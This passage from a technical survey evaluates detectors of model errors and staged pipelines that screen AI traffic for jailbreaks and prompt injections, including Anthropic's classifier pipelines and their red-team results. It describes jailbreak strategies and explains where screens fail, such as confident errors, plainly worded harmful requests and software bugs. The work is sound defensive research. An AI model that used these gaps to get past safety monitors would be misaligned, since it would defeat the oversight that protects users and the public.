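The model fails on 20% of unusual requests and 5% of usual ones, so unusualness does help predict errors. A detector that flagged exactly the 500 unusual requests would have an AUROC of 1 for detecting unusual requests but only 0.57 for detecting errors. It would catch 100 of the 575 errors, a recall of 17%, and 80% of the requests it flagged would be ones the model answers correctly. If the service declined to answer the flagged requests, its error rate would fall only from 5.75% to 5%. A better anomaly detector would not help, because this one already separates unusual requests from usual ones perfectly.

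Medical imaging provides examples for all four cells of such a table. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tested models that trace the outlines of organs and tumours. Accuracy usually fell on scans from a different source, but the models still traced some of those scans well and failed on several from the familiar source. The effect also depends on how the scans differ. In *CURE-OOD* (2026), which predicts patients' survival from scans, a change in slice thickness had less than a thirtieth of the effect of three other changes in how the scans were made.

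### Softmax confidence

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, defined the two tasks separately and proposed one simple score for both. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(class k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …).

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67. Doubling the raw scores raises it to 0.87.

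The table gives some of their AUROCs.

| What the classifier learned | Detecting its errors | Detecting unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 10 classes | 0.93 | 0.95 (photographs of scenes) |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.82 | 0.95 (product reviews) |
| Topics of newsgroup posts | 0.89 | 0.75 (five topics left out of training) |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 0.96 | 0.61 (blogs) |

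The score did better at one task on some data and at the other task on other data. Its value can also be misleadingly high. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, and the photograph classifier averaged 80% on the images it got wrong. The score is still useful for ranking inputs because confidence tends to be even higher when the answer is right.

### Selective prediction

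A system that answers some requests and declines others performs selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rules for balancing errors against the penalty for rejecting an input. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of requests the system answers and selective risk as the average loss on those requests. If each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, selective risk is the error rate on answered requests.

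Suppose a model gives ten answers, ranked from most to least confident, and the sixth, ninth and tenth are wrong. Answering only the top five gives 50% coverage and no errors. At 80% coverage the error rate is 1 in 8, or 12.5%, and at full coverage it is 30%. Plotting the error rate against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, is the average error rate over all ten cut-offs. Here it is 0.096, compared with an expected 0.30 for a random ranking and 0.065 for a ranking that puts all three errors last.

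A lower AURC can come from a better ranking or from a more accurate model, so a fair comparison of scores must use the same model. Comparing systems only by accuracy on the requests they answer is worse, because a system can raise its accuracy by answering fewer requests. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares language models' error rates at the same coverage.

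### Comparisons on image classifiers

Jaeger and colleagues (2023) ran a large comparison of confidence scores for image classifiers. They argued that research on misclassified inputs and research on unfamiliar inputs share the practical aim of preventing silent failures, and should use the same test. They evaluated each classifier and its confidence score together, measuring the errors that remained after they rejected answers with low confidence. The test images included familiar images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. Plain softmax confidence performed best overall.

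The result also held in medicine. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared nine scores on six medical datasets without distribution shifts, and none consistently beat the softmax baseline. They concluded that better detection of unfamiliar inputs does not necessarily improve detection of errors on familiar ones. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a medical benchmark with distribution shifts in which no single score was consistently best.

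Shin and Kim (2026) argue in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that most distance-based detectors measure how clearly an input belongs to one class rather than another, which softmax confidence already captures. Their own score instead measures how typical an input is of its predicted class, using a part of the features that confidence largely ignores. Adding this score to confidence worked at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 combinations of model and shift, though many of those may be ties. The gains were largest where confidence alone had performed worst. Distance was less successful in *ShiftGuard* (2026), where distance-based methods could not certify, from 250 images, an error rate of at most 5% among the answers they kept. That test used a single trained network and no shifted images.

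Conversely, confidence is a weak way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a familiar photograph containing several objects can leave a classifier unsure which label to give. Confidence-type scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They found a similar problem in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted over 95% of pairs from another collection, SNLI. That counts as a failure to detect unfamiliar data, but SNLI poses the same task with the same labels, so the model may have answered many of those pairs correctly.

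An operator can use both kinds of score. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept an answer only if the input's familiarity and the model's confidence each pass a separate threshold. Using both scores helped considerably on inputs very different from the training data but only marginally on similar ones. Their measure counts every accepted unfamiliar input as an error. This is fair when an image classifier has no label for the object shown, but it would also penalise a language model for correctly answering an unusual question.

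### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, a US hospital. They tested each on 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as fluid around the lungs. The test X-rays came from other NIH patients, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

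When one of the models, a convolutional network, reported a finding, it was wrong 64% of the time at NIH, the familiar hospital, compared with 47% at Stanford and 57% in Hanoi. The NIH rate was higher partly because the labels there came from automated reading of written reports and contain mistakes, while panels of radiologists labelled the other X-rays. Differences in how common each finding was probably also contributed. Still, flagging every X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital would have been a poor way to detect false findings.

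Confidence, the distance between the model's score and its decision threshold, was the most reliable signal of error overall, but a modest one. Its AUROC for reported findings ranged from 0.61 to 0.69 across both models and all sites. Keeping only the more confident half of the findings lowered the share of false ones by 6 to 14 percentage points. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, the share fell from 57% to 42%. Sending the less confident half to a radiologist there would catch about 410 of the 656 false findings and leave about 240 in place.

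Chapagai and colleagues also tried to detect errors by checking whether the model had relied on a plausible part of the image. They computed heatmaps of the areas that influenced each decision and measured how strongly these concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to confidence raised the AUROC by at most 0.011. In Hanoi it made the convolutional network's error detector worse, because concentrated heatmaps were associated with correct findings there but had been slightly more common with wrong findings at NIH. An operator who tunes such a check on familiar data can't assume that even the direction of the relationship will hold elsewhere.

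Resetting the decision threshold on a local sample would address some errors at the new hospitals more directly than screening patients one by one. The convolutional network detected 42% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH and under 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked Stanford patients well, with an AUROC above 0.82.

### Language models

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) tested in *LPDS* whether a language model is more likely to answer a question wrongly when the question is unusual. They took 100 templates from each of three sets of problems in school mathematics, finance and engineering, and filled each template with 1,000 combinations of names and numbers. In one template, the model must calculate how long someone needs to peel and sauté a given quantity of shrimp. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the three problem sets and three Llama models with 3, 8 and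 70 billion parameters.

| Score | AUROC for wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Perplexity of the question | 0.49–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the question's embedding | 0.53–0.58 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.32–0.50 |
| Self-certainty of the answer | 0.48–0.74 |
| Word-level edit distance to the nearest correct answer | 0.66–0.84 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the answer's activations | 0.67–0.87 |

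Scores computed from the question alone barely beat chance. Confidence was also unreliable. Self-certainty, which measures how strongly the model's predictions concentrate on a few tokens, reached 0.74 only for the largest model on school mathematics. On the same problems, that model's wrong answers usually had lower perplexity than its right ones.

The last two scores compare an answer with up to 200 correct answers to the same template. They detect unusual answers rather than unusual questions, and did much better. An operator needs correct answers to nearly identical questions to use them, so they might suit a service that fills in the same tax form thousands of times but not a general assistant. Mondorf and colleagues also put the input scores at a disadvantage by comparing questions only within a template, where the wording is almost the same. A screen based on input scores might do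 better at separating hard topics from easy ones. The Llama models are also much weaker than current models.

For some kinds of text, the input can help predict errors. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) used the probabilities of the input's tokens to predict errors on five datasets of idiomatic, figurative or context-sensitive language, and did better than standard baselines. A model can make an error because it misreads an idiom, which may show in the token probabilities, whereas an arithmetic slip happens later, while the model is working out the answer.

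Asking a model to check its own answer can also help predict errors. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared this with a confidence score based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. For Qwen-7B on science questions, self-checking lowered the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. If the operator accepted at most 10% errors, the model could answer 46% of questions instead of 1%. On questions that invite common misconceptions, self-checking lowered the error rate at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them lowered it to 37.5%.

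### Differences from screening for misuse

A score that an attacker could defeat may still be useful for finding errors, because an honest user who asks a hard question isn't trying to get past the screen. First-token confidence, for example, fell to about chance on jailbreaks optimised against it, but users don't optimise ordinary questions to make a model confidently wrong. The operator still has to watch for drift, as the X-ray results show.

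Errors are also far more common than misuse on most services. In the table of 10,000 requests, 5.75% of answers are wrong. At that rate, a screen with 50% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 23%, compared with 0.05% for misuse that occurs in 1 in 10,000 requests. Labels are easier to collect for the same reason. A random sample of 1,000 requests and their answers would contain about 58 errors but have only a one-in-ten chance of containing any misuse. The sample would also include errors on ordinary requests, which account for 475 of the 575 errors in the table.

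When a request is flagged as likely to cause an error, the operator usually gets a second opinion from a person or another model instead of refusing the request. A false alarm then wastes some time, and the benefit depends on whether the second person or model does better on the flagged requests. A model with similar training may repeat the mistake. The operator can also let the first model answer and use signals from the answer, as long as nobody acts on it before the check. This doesn't work for an agent that sends emails during its task, because they go out before the check. LumiMAS, which detects failures in agent systems, has the same problem.

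Checking the input alone makes the most sense when no answer could be right. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes systems that read photographs of the retina but sometimes receive pictures of the outside of the eye or chest X-rays. Any diagnosis of retinal disease from a chest X-ray is meaningless, so the system should reject the image even if the classifier is confident.

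## Staged pipelines tested for accuracy, cost and latency

### Average cost, recall and delay

In a two-stage pipeline, every request goes through the first check and a share e goes on to the second. If the checks cost c₁ and c₂ per request, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂.

With a first-check cost of c₁ = 1, a second-check cost of c₂ = 45 and an escalation rate of e = 20%, the average cost per request is 1 + 9 = 10, compared with 45 for running the second check on everything. The second check still accounts for 90% of the cost, so escalating fewer requests saves more than making the first check cheaper. Halving the escalation rate to 10%, about the rate in one version of Anthropic's two-stage classifier, lowers the average to 5.5, while halving the cost of the first check lowers it only to 9.5.

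The pipeline costs less than the second check alone as long as e stays below 1 − c₁/c₂, which is 98% here. If the first check cost 20 instead of 1, the limit would be 56%. When harmful requests are rare, nearly all escalated requests are harmless, so e is nearly equal to the first stage's false-positive rate.

A staged pipeline's total recall is the first stage's recall times the share of escalated harmful requests that the second check catches. That share can't exceed 1, so even a perfect second check can't raise total recall above the first stage's. The table uses invented figures for three thresholds. In this example, the second check catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary ones, and its errors are independent of the first stage's.

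| Ordinary requests escalated | Harmful requests escalated | Final recall | Final false-positive rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 54% | 0.02% | 1.45 |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 0.2% | 5.5 |
| 30% | 98% | 88% | 0.6% | 14.5 |
| 100% (no first check) | 100% | 90% | 2% | 45 |

Escalating 30% of requests costs about a third as much as checking everything and loses only 2 points of recall. It also flags fewer honest users, because both stages must be wrong to cause a false alarm. Some first stages can refuse requests as well as escalate them, in which case total recall can't exceed the share of harmful requests that the first stage refuses or escalates.

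The mean delay follows the same formula, but it doesn't show the longest waits. If the first check takes 5 milliseconds, the second takes 500, and the first escalates 2% of requests, the mean delay is 5 + 0.02 × 500 = 15 milliseconds, but 98% of requests wait 5 milliseconds and 2% wait 505. Because the first check escalates more than 1% of requests, the 99th percentile is also 505. If it escalated 0.5%, the 99th percentile would fall to 5, while the worst case would stay at 505. The long waits are also spread unevenly across users, and someone whose work is always unusual, like the knitter, might wait half a second every time.

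These figures are for checks that run one after the other before the model starts. If the model needs 300 milliseconds to produce its first word, the user waits 305 milliseconds, or 805 if the request is escalated. If the service instead starts the first check and the model together, and holds back the answer until the checks finish, the user waits 300 milliseconds, or 505 after an escalation. Starting both checks at once would save an escalated request only 5 more milliseconds and, at the costs above, raise the price of every request to 46.

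### GuardChain

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested GuardChain, a three-stage pipeline for detecting jailbreaks. The first stage is a list of regular expressions (text patterns) that match known signs of injected instructions or system commands. The second is a classifier that runs on an ordinary processor. The third is Mamba, a small language model with 130 million parameters that runs on a graphics processor.

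For the second stage they compared three support vector machines, LightGBM and a random forest. All five use weighted counts of words, two-word phrases or short runs of characters, plus eight simple measures such as length and the share of punctuation. A linear support vector machine multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. The linear version, LightGBM and the random forest are supervised classifiers, unlike the one-class support vector machine, so their accuracy doesn't indicate how well an anomaly detector such as Isolation Forest would perform.

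GuardChain's second stage gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1. With a decision boundary of 0.5 and a margin of 0.15, it blocks prompts scoring above 0.65, allows those below 0.35 and escalates the rest. It therefore escalates the prompts whose classification is least certain, whereas an anomaly screen escalates those with the highest scores.

The data came from nine public collections, with 43,523 prompts left after duplicates were removed. In the familiar test, prompts from all nine collections were split at random into training and test sets. In the new-source test, the classifiers were trained on four collections and tested on the other five. The third test used the familiar prompts with disguised spelling, such as digits in place of letters, typing errors and invisible characters.

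| Classifier | F1, familiar | F1, new sources | F1, disguised | Delay | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (words) | 0.964 | 0.424 | 0.910 | 3.4 ms | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 | 49.4 ms | $2.77 |
| Mamba | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 | 24.3 ms | $6.80 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 0.645 | 0.684 | 27.5 ms | $7.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 | 48.5 ms | $13.54 |

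On familiar attacks, LightGBM came within 0.01 of Gemma at about a fifth of the cost. It was no faster, so the saving comes entirely from the price of the machine, which is $0.20 an hour with an ordinary processor and $1.01 with a graphics processor. Majhi and colleagues timed each classifier on their own servers, one request at a time, and multiplied the times by the list prices of smaller rented machines. A busy service can run many requests through a graphics processor at once, which would narrow the cost gap. The support vector machine is both faster and cheaper. By the published figures, DeBERTa costs 45 times as much as the support vector machine, which is the ratio in the example above. The published formula, however, gives $0.19 for the support vector machine and a ratio of about 41.

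The test sets contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic. Attacks make up slightly more than half of the familiar and disguised prompts (Majhi and colleagues give 55%) and 97% of those from new sources. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.70 on the first two sets and 0.985 on the third. On the familiar set, LightGBM caught 96% of attacks and wrongly flagged 68 of 2,756 harmless prompts, or 2.5%, for a precision of 98%. If 100 in a million requests were harmful, the same rates would give a precision of 0.4%.

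The next table compares the full pipeline, with LightGBM as its second stage, with two of its parts.

| Test | LightGBM alone | Mamba alone | GuardChain | Share reaching Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.968, 49 ms | 0.960, 24 ms | 0.911, 33 ms | 1.9% |
| New sources | 0.412, 49 ms | 0.981, 24 ms | 0.573, 43 ms | 20.3% |
| Disguised | 0.948, 66 ms | 0.927, 24 ms | 0.942, 39 ms | 3.8% |

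On familiar prompts, the pipeline was less accurate than LightGBM alone. Its F1 of 0.911 implies at least 500 errors in 5,924 prompts, compared with 199 for LightGBM. The regular expressions are the likely cause, because they settled 18% of the familiar prompts but under 5% of the disguised ones, where F1 hardly fell.

The pipeline was also slower than Mamba alone in all three tests, because LightGBM takes twice as long as Mamba, but it costs less. On familiar traffic, LightGBM examined 82% of prompts and Mamba 1.9%, so the cost is about 0.82 × $2.77 + 0.019 × $6.80 = $2.40 per million, compared with $6.80 for Mamba alone. For the new sources, Majhi and colleagues give $3.58, but that figure omits the cost of running LightGBM on the prompts it escalated to Mamba. Including that cost gives $2.77 + 0.203 × $6.80 = $4.15, a saving of 39% rather than 47%.

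How much time a pipeline saves depends heavily on how well its early stages fit the task. On personal data such as account details, GuardChain's mean delay was 2.9 milliseconds, compared with 53 for LightGBM alone, presumably because regular expressions settled most cases. On toxic comments, by contrast, LightGBM's best threshold was 0.15, so a margin of 0.15 on either side covered every score from 0 to 0.30. The pipeline escalated 99.5% of the comments, and its mean delay rose to 74.5 milliseconds, about the sum of the two stages' delays.

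### Confident errors on new attacks

None of the word-count classifiers exceeded an F1 of 0.43 on the new sources. LightGBM detected 26% of the attacks there and the random forest only 6%. The four training collections contain mostly jailbreak wordings, while several of the new ones, including AdvBench, consist of plainly worded harmful requests. A word-count classifier learns no weights for words absent from its training data, so it gives a low score to an attack made up of such words.

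The pipeline can't correct confident errors, because it escalates only uncertain prompts. Before any escalation, regular expressions and LightGBM together passed 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks, or 72%, as benign. Majhi and colleagues describe all of these as confident errors, but escalation caught 397 of them, so some must have been uncertain enough to escalate. The other 1,910, or 60% of all attacks, got through. Most of them probably never reached Mamba, which caught 97.5% of the attacks when it examined every prompt. The change-point gate in front of Llama Guard limits recall in the same way.

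A wider margin helps only with errors near the boundary. Widening it from 0.05 to 0.15 increased F1 on the new sources from 0.478 to 0.573 and added about 3.5 milliseconds to the mean delay.

An anomaly score might help more. A prompt full of words absent from the classifier's training data is unusual by definition, and a detector could measure that directly. The pipeline would then escalate a prompt if the classifier's confidence is low or if the prompt is unlike the training data. Majhi and colleagues suggest something similar for disguised text, widening the margin when many of a prompt's character sequences are new, but they leave it to future work. Such a rule would also send the lace pattern to the second check, so better recall would come with more escalations.

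Mamba's 0.981 on the new sources needs some caution. It is slightly below the score for flagging everything, and Mamba wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts. All the tests used the same version of Mamba, so if its jailbreak training drew on the mixed collection, it had already been trained on prompts from the five "new" sources. That could have raised its score considerably, since Gemma's F1 on this test rose from 0.795 to 0.997 when it was trained on the mixed collection. A LightGBM that seems to have been trained the same way reached 0.991.

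The fairest comparison is therefore between models trained only on the four older sources. LightGBM caught 26% of the new attacks, DeBERTa 48% and Gemma 67%, so larger language models generalize better to new sources.

### Disguised spelling

On disguised prompts the order reverses, and LightGBM leads Gemma by 26 points of F1. This is surprising because word counts seem a poor basis for recognising misspelled words, but different training data probably explains it. In two other experiments on the same disguised prompts, LightGBM's F1 was only about 0.35, most likely because it had trained on clean text. That would mean its 0.948 score here comes from a version trained on disguised text. If Gemma trained only on clean text, as seems likely, it would lead in an even comparison.

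In those further experiments, the support vector machine made a better first stage than LightGBM because it was less confident in its errors on disguised prompts. The two are about equally accurate on familiar prompts. With a margin of 0.35, the support vector machine escalated 55% of the disguised prompts, and the pipeline reached an F1 of 0.82. LightGBM with the same margin escalated 34%, and the pipeline reached 0.65. At the published prices, the pipeline would cost about $3.90 per million requests with the support vector machine, which is the cheaper classifier, and about $5.10 with LightGBM.

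Majhi and colleagues also trained a small model to decide which prompts to escalate. On familiar prompts, it did slightly better than a fixed margin of 0.10 and escalated only 1.1% of them. On disguised prompts, it escalated 0.4% and its F1 fell to 0.31, below the fixed margin's 0.39, because it had learned from clean text to accept the first stage's results.

The second stage must also detect the same kind of prompt as the first. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0 on all three tests. Its categories cover harmful content, but many of the test prompts only tell the model to ignore its rules. If an operator escalated those prompts to this guard, it would clear nearly all of them.

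### Recall at a 1% false-positive rate

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) measured the recall of detectors allowed to flag only 1% of ordinary requests. F1 on a set that is half attacks gives little idea of how a detector performs under that limit. They trained detectors on a mixture of jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and prompt injections, then tested them on prompts from the same sources and on three new sets. The first combines harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions. The second combines injections with harmless prompts that contain suspicious words such as "ignore" or "system". The third is a larger injection benchmark from the company Qualifire.

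| Detector | Familiar sources | HarmBench | Injections and lookalikes | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 28% | 11% | 23% | 4% |
| Embedding with a linear classifier | 51% | 19% | 1% | 6% |
| RoBERTa | 55% | 44% | 11% | 10% |
| DeBERTa | 74% | 34% | 35% | 10% |
| RoBERTa with scores from written rules | 56% | 46% | 28% | 12% |

Every detector's recall dropped outside the familiar sources, and no detector was best on every set. A detector based on word counts beat RoBERTa on the lookalike set, whose harmless prompts were meant to confuse detectors. Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard, a publicly available tool, without retraining it. It caught none of the injections in the lookalike set at a 1% false-positive rate, but did better on the Qualifire set than the detectors they compared it with.

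AUROC would have hidden much of this. The embedding classifier had a seemingly adequate AUROC of 0.80 on the Qualifire set, but it caught only 6% of the injections at the threshold an operator might be able to use in practice.

These detectors were trained on only 694 prompts, so a company with a large collection of labelled attacks could probably do better. The familiar test set contained 40 harmless prompts, so one false alarm would be 2.5% and "1%" there means no false alarms. Each figure is an average over three random splits of the training data, and DeBERTa's 35% on the lookalikes had a standard deviation of 19 points. The threshold for each test set came from that set's own harmless prompts, whereas an operator has to choose it from past traffic.

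One combination tested was a small staged pipeline. It used the embedding classifier's result when that classifier was confident and passed uncertain prompts to a second detector, apparently one based on word counts and written rules. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell in all four tests, most steeply on familiar sources, from 51% to 6%. The second detector was weaker than the first on most of the sets. Mixing scores from two detectors can also put a few harmless prompts at the top of the ranking, which is enough to sharply reduce recall at such a strict threshold.

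### Holding out whole types of jailbreak

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, got much better results on new attacks by defining "new" differently. They sorted jailbreaks by strategy, such as asking the model to play a character or giving it a moral argument for breaking its rules. They then trained a BERT classifier on data that excluded one strategy and tested it on that strategy.

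| Held-out type | Recall |
|---|---|
| Playing a character | 96% |
| Acting as a superior model | 100% |
| Entering an unrestricted "sudo" mode | 100% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | 92% |

The three types in the middle of the table belong to one broader group, so removing one still left similar types in the training data. Ethical appeals resemble the other types least, and the classifier missed more of them than of any other type. A classifier had assigned most of the type labels, with an accuracy somewhat above 80%, so some examples of a "held-out" type may have stayed in the training data under another label.

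Recall on new types was 92% or more, far above the 48% that DeBERTa, a related model, reached on new sources in the GuardChain tests. This is probably because new types from the same collections still share a lot with the old ones. Hawkins and colleagues found that jailbreaks often mention OpenAI, ethics and guidelines, whatever their strategy. A classifier that has learned these patterns will recognise a new strategy written by the same community, but a plain request for something harmful contains none of them. The harmless prompts all came from a single collection, which may also have made them easier to tell apart from the attacks.

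Only BERT was tested on held-out jailbreak types, so the result doesn't show how well a low-compute first stage would detect them. On types that were in the training data, BERT caught 98% of jailbreaks and LightGBM using word counts caught 93%. LightGBM using embeddings from a BERT model without further training caught only 78%, so word counts worked better for a low-compute first stage on these familiar types.

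### A pipeline for computer-security events

The most detailed measurements of delay across stages come from computer security. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company with 200 employees whose systems produce over 400,000 log events a day, such as logins, file reads and program starts. The pipeline has the same structure as one that monitors requests to an AI system, though its inputs are log events. Fast detectors check every event. A second step combines signals about the same person or device into alerts, giving less weight to rules that fire often. A language model then closes the alerts it classifies as harmless.

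In one two-day run, 422,509 events a day produced 4,732 signals and 85 alerts for the language model, or about one alert for every 5,000 events. Another 21 rare and severe signals went straight to human analysts. The detectors took 11 microseconds per event. A call to the language model took 0.9 seconds with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 6.1 seconds with Gemini 4.

With Gemini 4, the formula gives an average time per event of 11 microseconds plus 0.0002 × 6.1 seconds, or about 1.2 milliseconds. The model accounts for 99% of that time even though it receives only 0.02% of events. Its calls cost $0.76 a day, compared with $0.0001 for the detectors. Sending it every event would cost about $3,800 a day and require about 30 calls to be running at any time.

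The company's systems keep running while the language model in this pipeline processes an alert, so a slow call delays only that alert. A request screen can work the same way if the operator only wants to review misuse afterwards. If the operator needs a decision before the deployed model answers, a user whose request is escalated would wait the full 0.9 or 6.1 seconds.

The language model also closed alerts for real attacks. In a run with 73 attacks, the earlier stages detected 39. After the language model closed the alerts it classified as harmless, 27 attacks still had an alert with Gemini 4 and 22 with Flash-Lite. False alarms fell from 33 a day to about 3, but that figure alone can overstate how well the second stage works because it leaves out the lost attacks.

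Canale reduced these losses by limiting what the model could decide. The revised pipeline sends alerts with a very high risk score to analysts without a model call, and the model can close other alerts only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. The earlier stages also combine evidence across linked people, devices and programs, so an attack often has several alerts. Over three simulated periods, this pipeline detected 127 of 209 attacks, and the model's verdict made no difference for 102 of those. The model lost none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 18 to 6 a day. In three further periods, it lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict. An operator of an AI service could similarly let the second check clear only requests with middling first-stage scores, but would then refuse or review more harmless requests with high scores.

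Anomaly detectors did poorly on their own. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, Isolation Forest found 3% of attacks. At its own threshold it found 36%, but with 270 false alarms a day. Within the ten-alarm limit, a detector of unusual event sequences found 4%, and the best combination of tuned rules, behaviour profiles and links between systems found 71%. These results come from a simulation with about 35 attacks a day for 200 employees. A real company would face far fewer attacks, so a much larger share of its alerts would be false. On 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the pipelines together raised only one correct alert within the limit.

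As in the jailbreak studies, detection was worse on new kinds of attack. The revised pipeline detected 88% of attacks of the types that Canale had used to tune its rules and 17% of attacks of other types. Attackers who know how a screen works can lower its recall further.

The simulation also measured delays from batching and overload, which average processing time does not include. When the pipeline released alerts as they arose, the median time to detect an attack was 3 seconds. The median rose to 260 seconds when it released alerts every five minutes and to 2,330 seconds when it released them hourly, but recall did not change. In an overload test, events arrived faster than one detector could process them. When the detector queued them all, it kept its recall of 70%, but the 99th-percentile delay reached 4.7 hours. When it discarded a quarter of the events, the delay stayed at about a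 minute and recall fell by one percentage point. At a still higher load, it had to discard 72% of events, and recall fell to 43%.

Chatbot users won't wait hours for a reply, so the operator of a staged pipeline has to decide in advance what to do with escalated requests when the second check can't keep up. The operator can either refuse them or let them through without the second check and accept lower recall.

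## What operators report and what a single request cannot show

Some AI companies have published accounts of the screens they run on real traffic. Anthropic's account of its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, contains the most figures.

### Anthropic's two pipelines

Anthropic's classifier was harder to fool when it judged the prompt and the answer together, but it used 50% more computation than the older pair of separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a smaller language model in front of it to screen all traffic. The smaller model used about a third as much computation as the main classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and escalated about 10% of traffic to it.

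If the Haiku classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units. The small model's share is 0.333/0.433, or 77%, which matches the published share. Unlike in the earlier example with a cost ratio of 1 to 45, making the small model cheaper would save more than lowering the escalation rate. Halving the small model's cost would save 38% of the total, while halving the escalation rate would save only about 12%.

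Anthropic's production system replaces the small model with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier also reads the exchange, and the system decides by a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Ignoring the probe's own compute, the system uses an average of 0.055 units of compute, 7.9 times less than with the small model, which is consistent with the published reduction of about eightfold.

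| System | Computation, relative to the older pair | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small model, then Haiku classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and Haiku classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

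Staging produced only part of these savings. Computation fell by a factor of 5.4 between the single classifier and the small-model pipeline, but the newer Haiku classifier alone accounts for a factor of about 3.

The refusal rate of 0.050% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system classified real traffic without acting on the results. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. The difference is smaller when compared with their own rebuilt version of that system, which had a rate of 0.073%, and the production system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The false-positive rate can't be calculated from the refusal rate alone, and nobody reported how many of the refused requests were harmful. If 100 requests in a million were harmful and the system refused all of them, 400 of its 500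 refusals would still be mistakes.

An average refusal rate can also hide differences between users. When every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A biologist might therefore be refused far more often than the average user.

In the red-team tests, an attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Testers found only one in the production system in about 1,700 hours of attempts. It took 30 hours to discover, and nobody got all eight answers. A single discovery is weak evidence for a rate. If discoveries are independent, a system as weak as the oldest one would have about a 12% chance of yielding no more than one vulnerability over 198,000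 queries. Attackers can also be stronger than bounty hunters. Experts outside the programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on most questions in a domain) for the small-model pipeline.

Combining a probe with a separate classifier seems to help because their errors are more independent than those of two language models, which matters for any staged pipeline. On about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the small language model's scores did. The probe and the Haiku classifier together also stopped more attacks than the two language models together. The researchers chose the weights on the same test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

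Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could work as jailbreaks. Tests of a classifier on its own would miss these bugs.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

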